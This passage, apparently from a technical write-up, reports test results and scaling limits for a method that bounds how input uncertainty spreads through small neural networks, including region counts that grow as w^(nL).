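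In tests on small networks with one to three random inputs, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076. Estimates from 100 million random samples still fell outside the bounds in places, at an average of seven out of 20 points in a test on diabetes data. These misses are minor because the typical error of such an estimate is at most 0.00005, so it can fall outside the bounds only where they are almost equal.

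The main obstacle is the number of regions, which can grow as w^(nL), where w is the width of the widest layer, n is the number of inputs and L is the number of layers. For three layers of 12 units, that is about three million with two inputs and about 2 × 10³² with ten. The user must also know the input distribution and be able to confine the inputs to a bounded range. Even then, the bounds describe only how input noise spreads through the network, so they would be just as tight for a network whose predictions were wrong.
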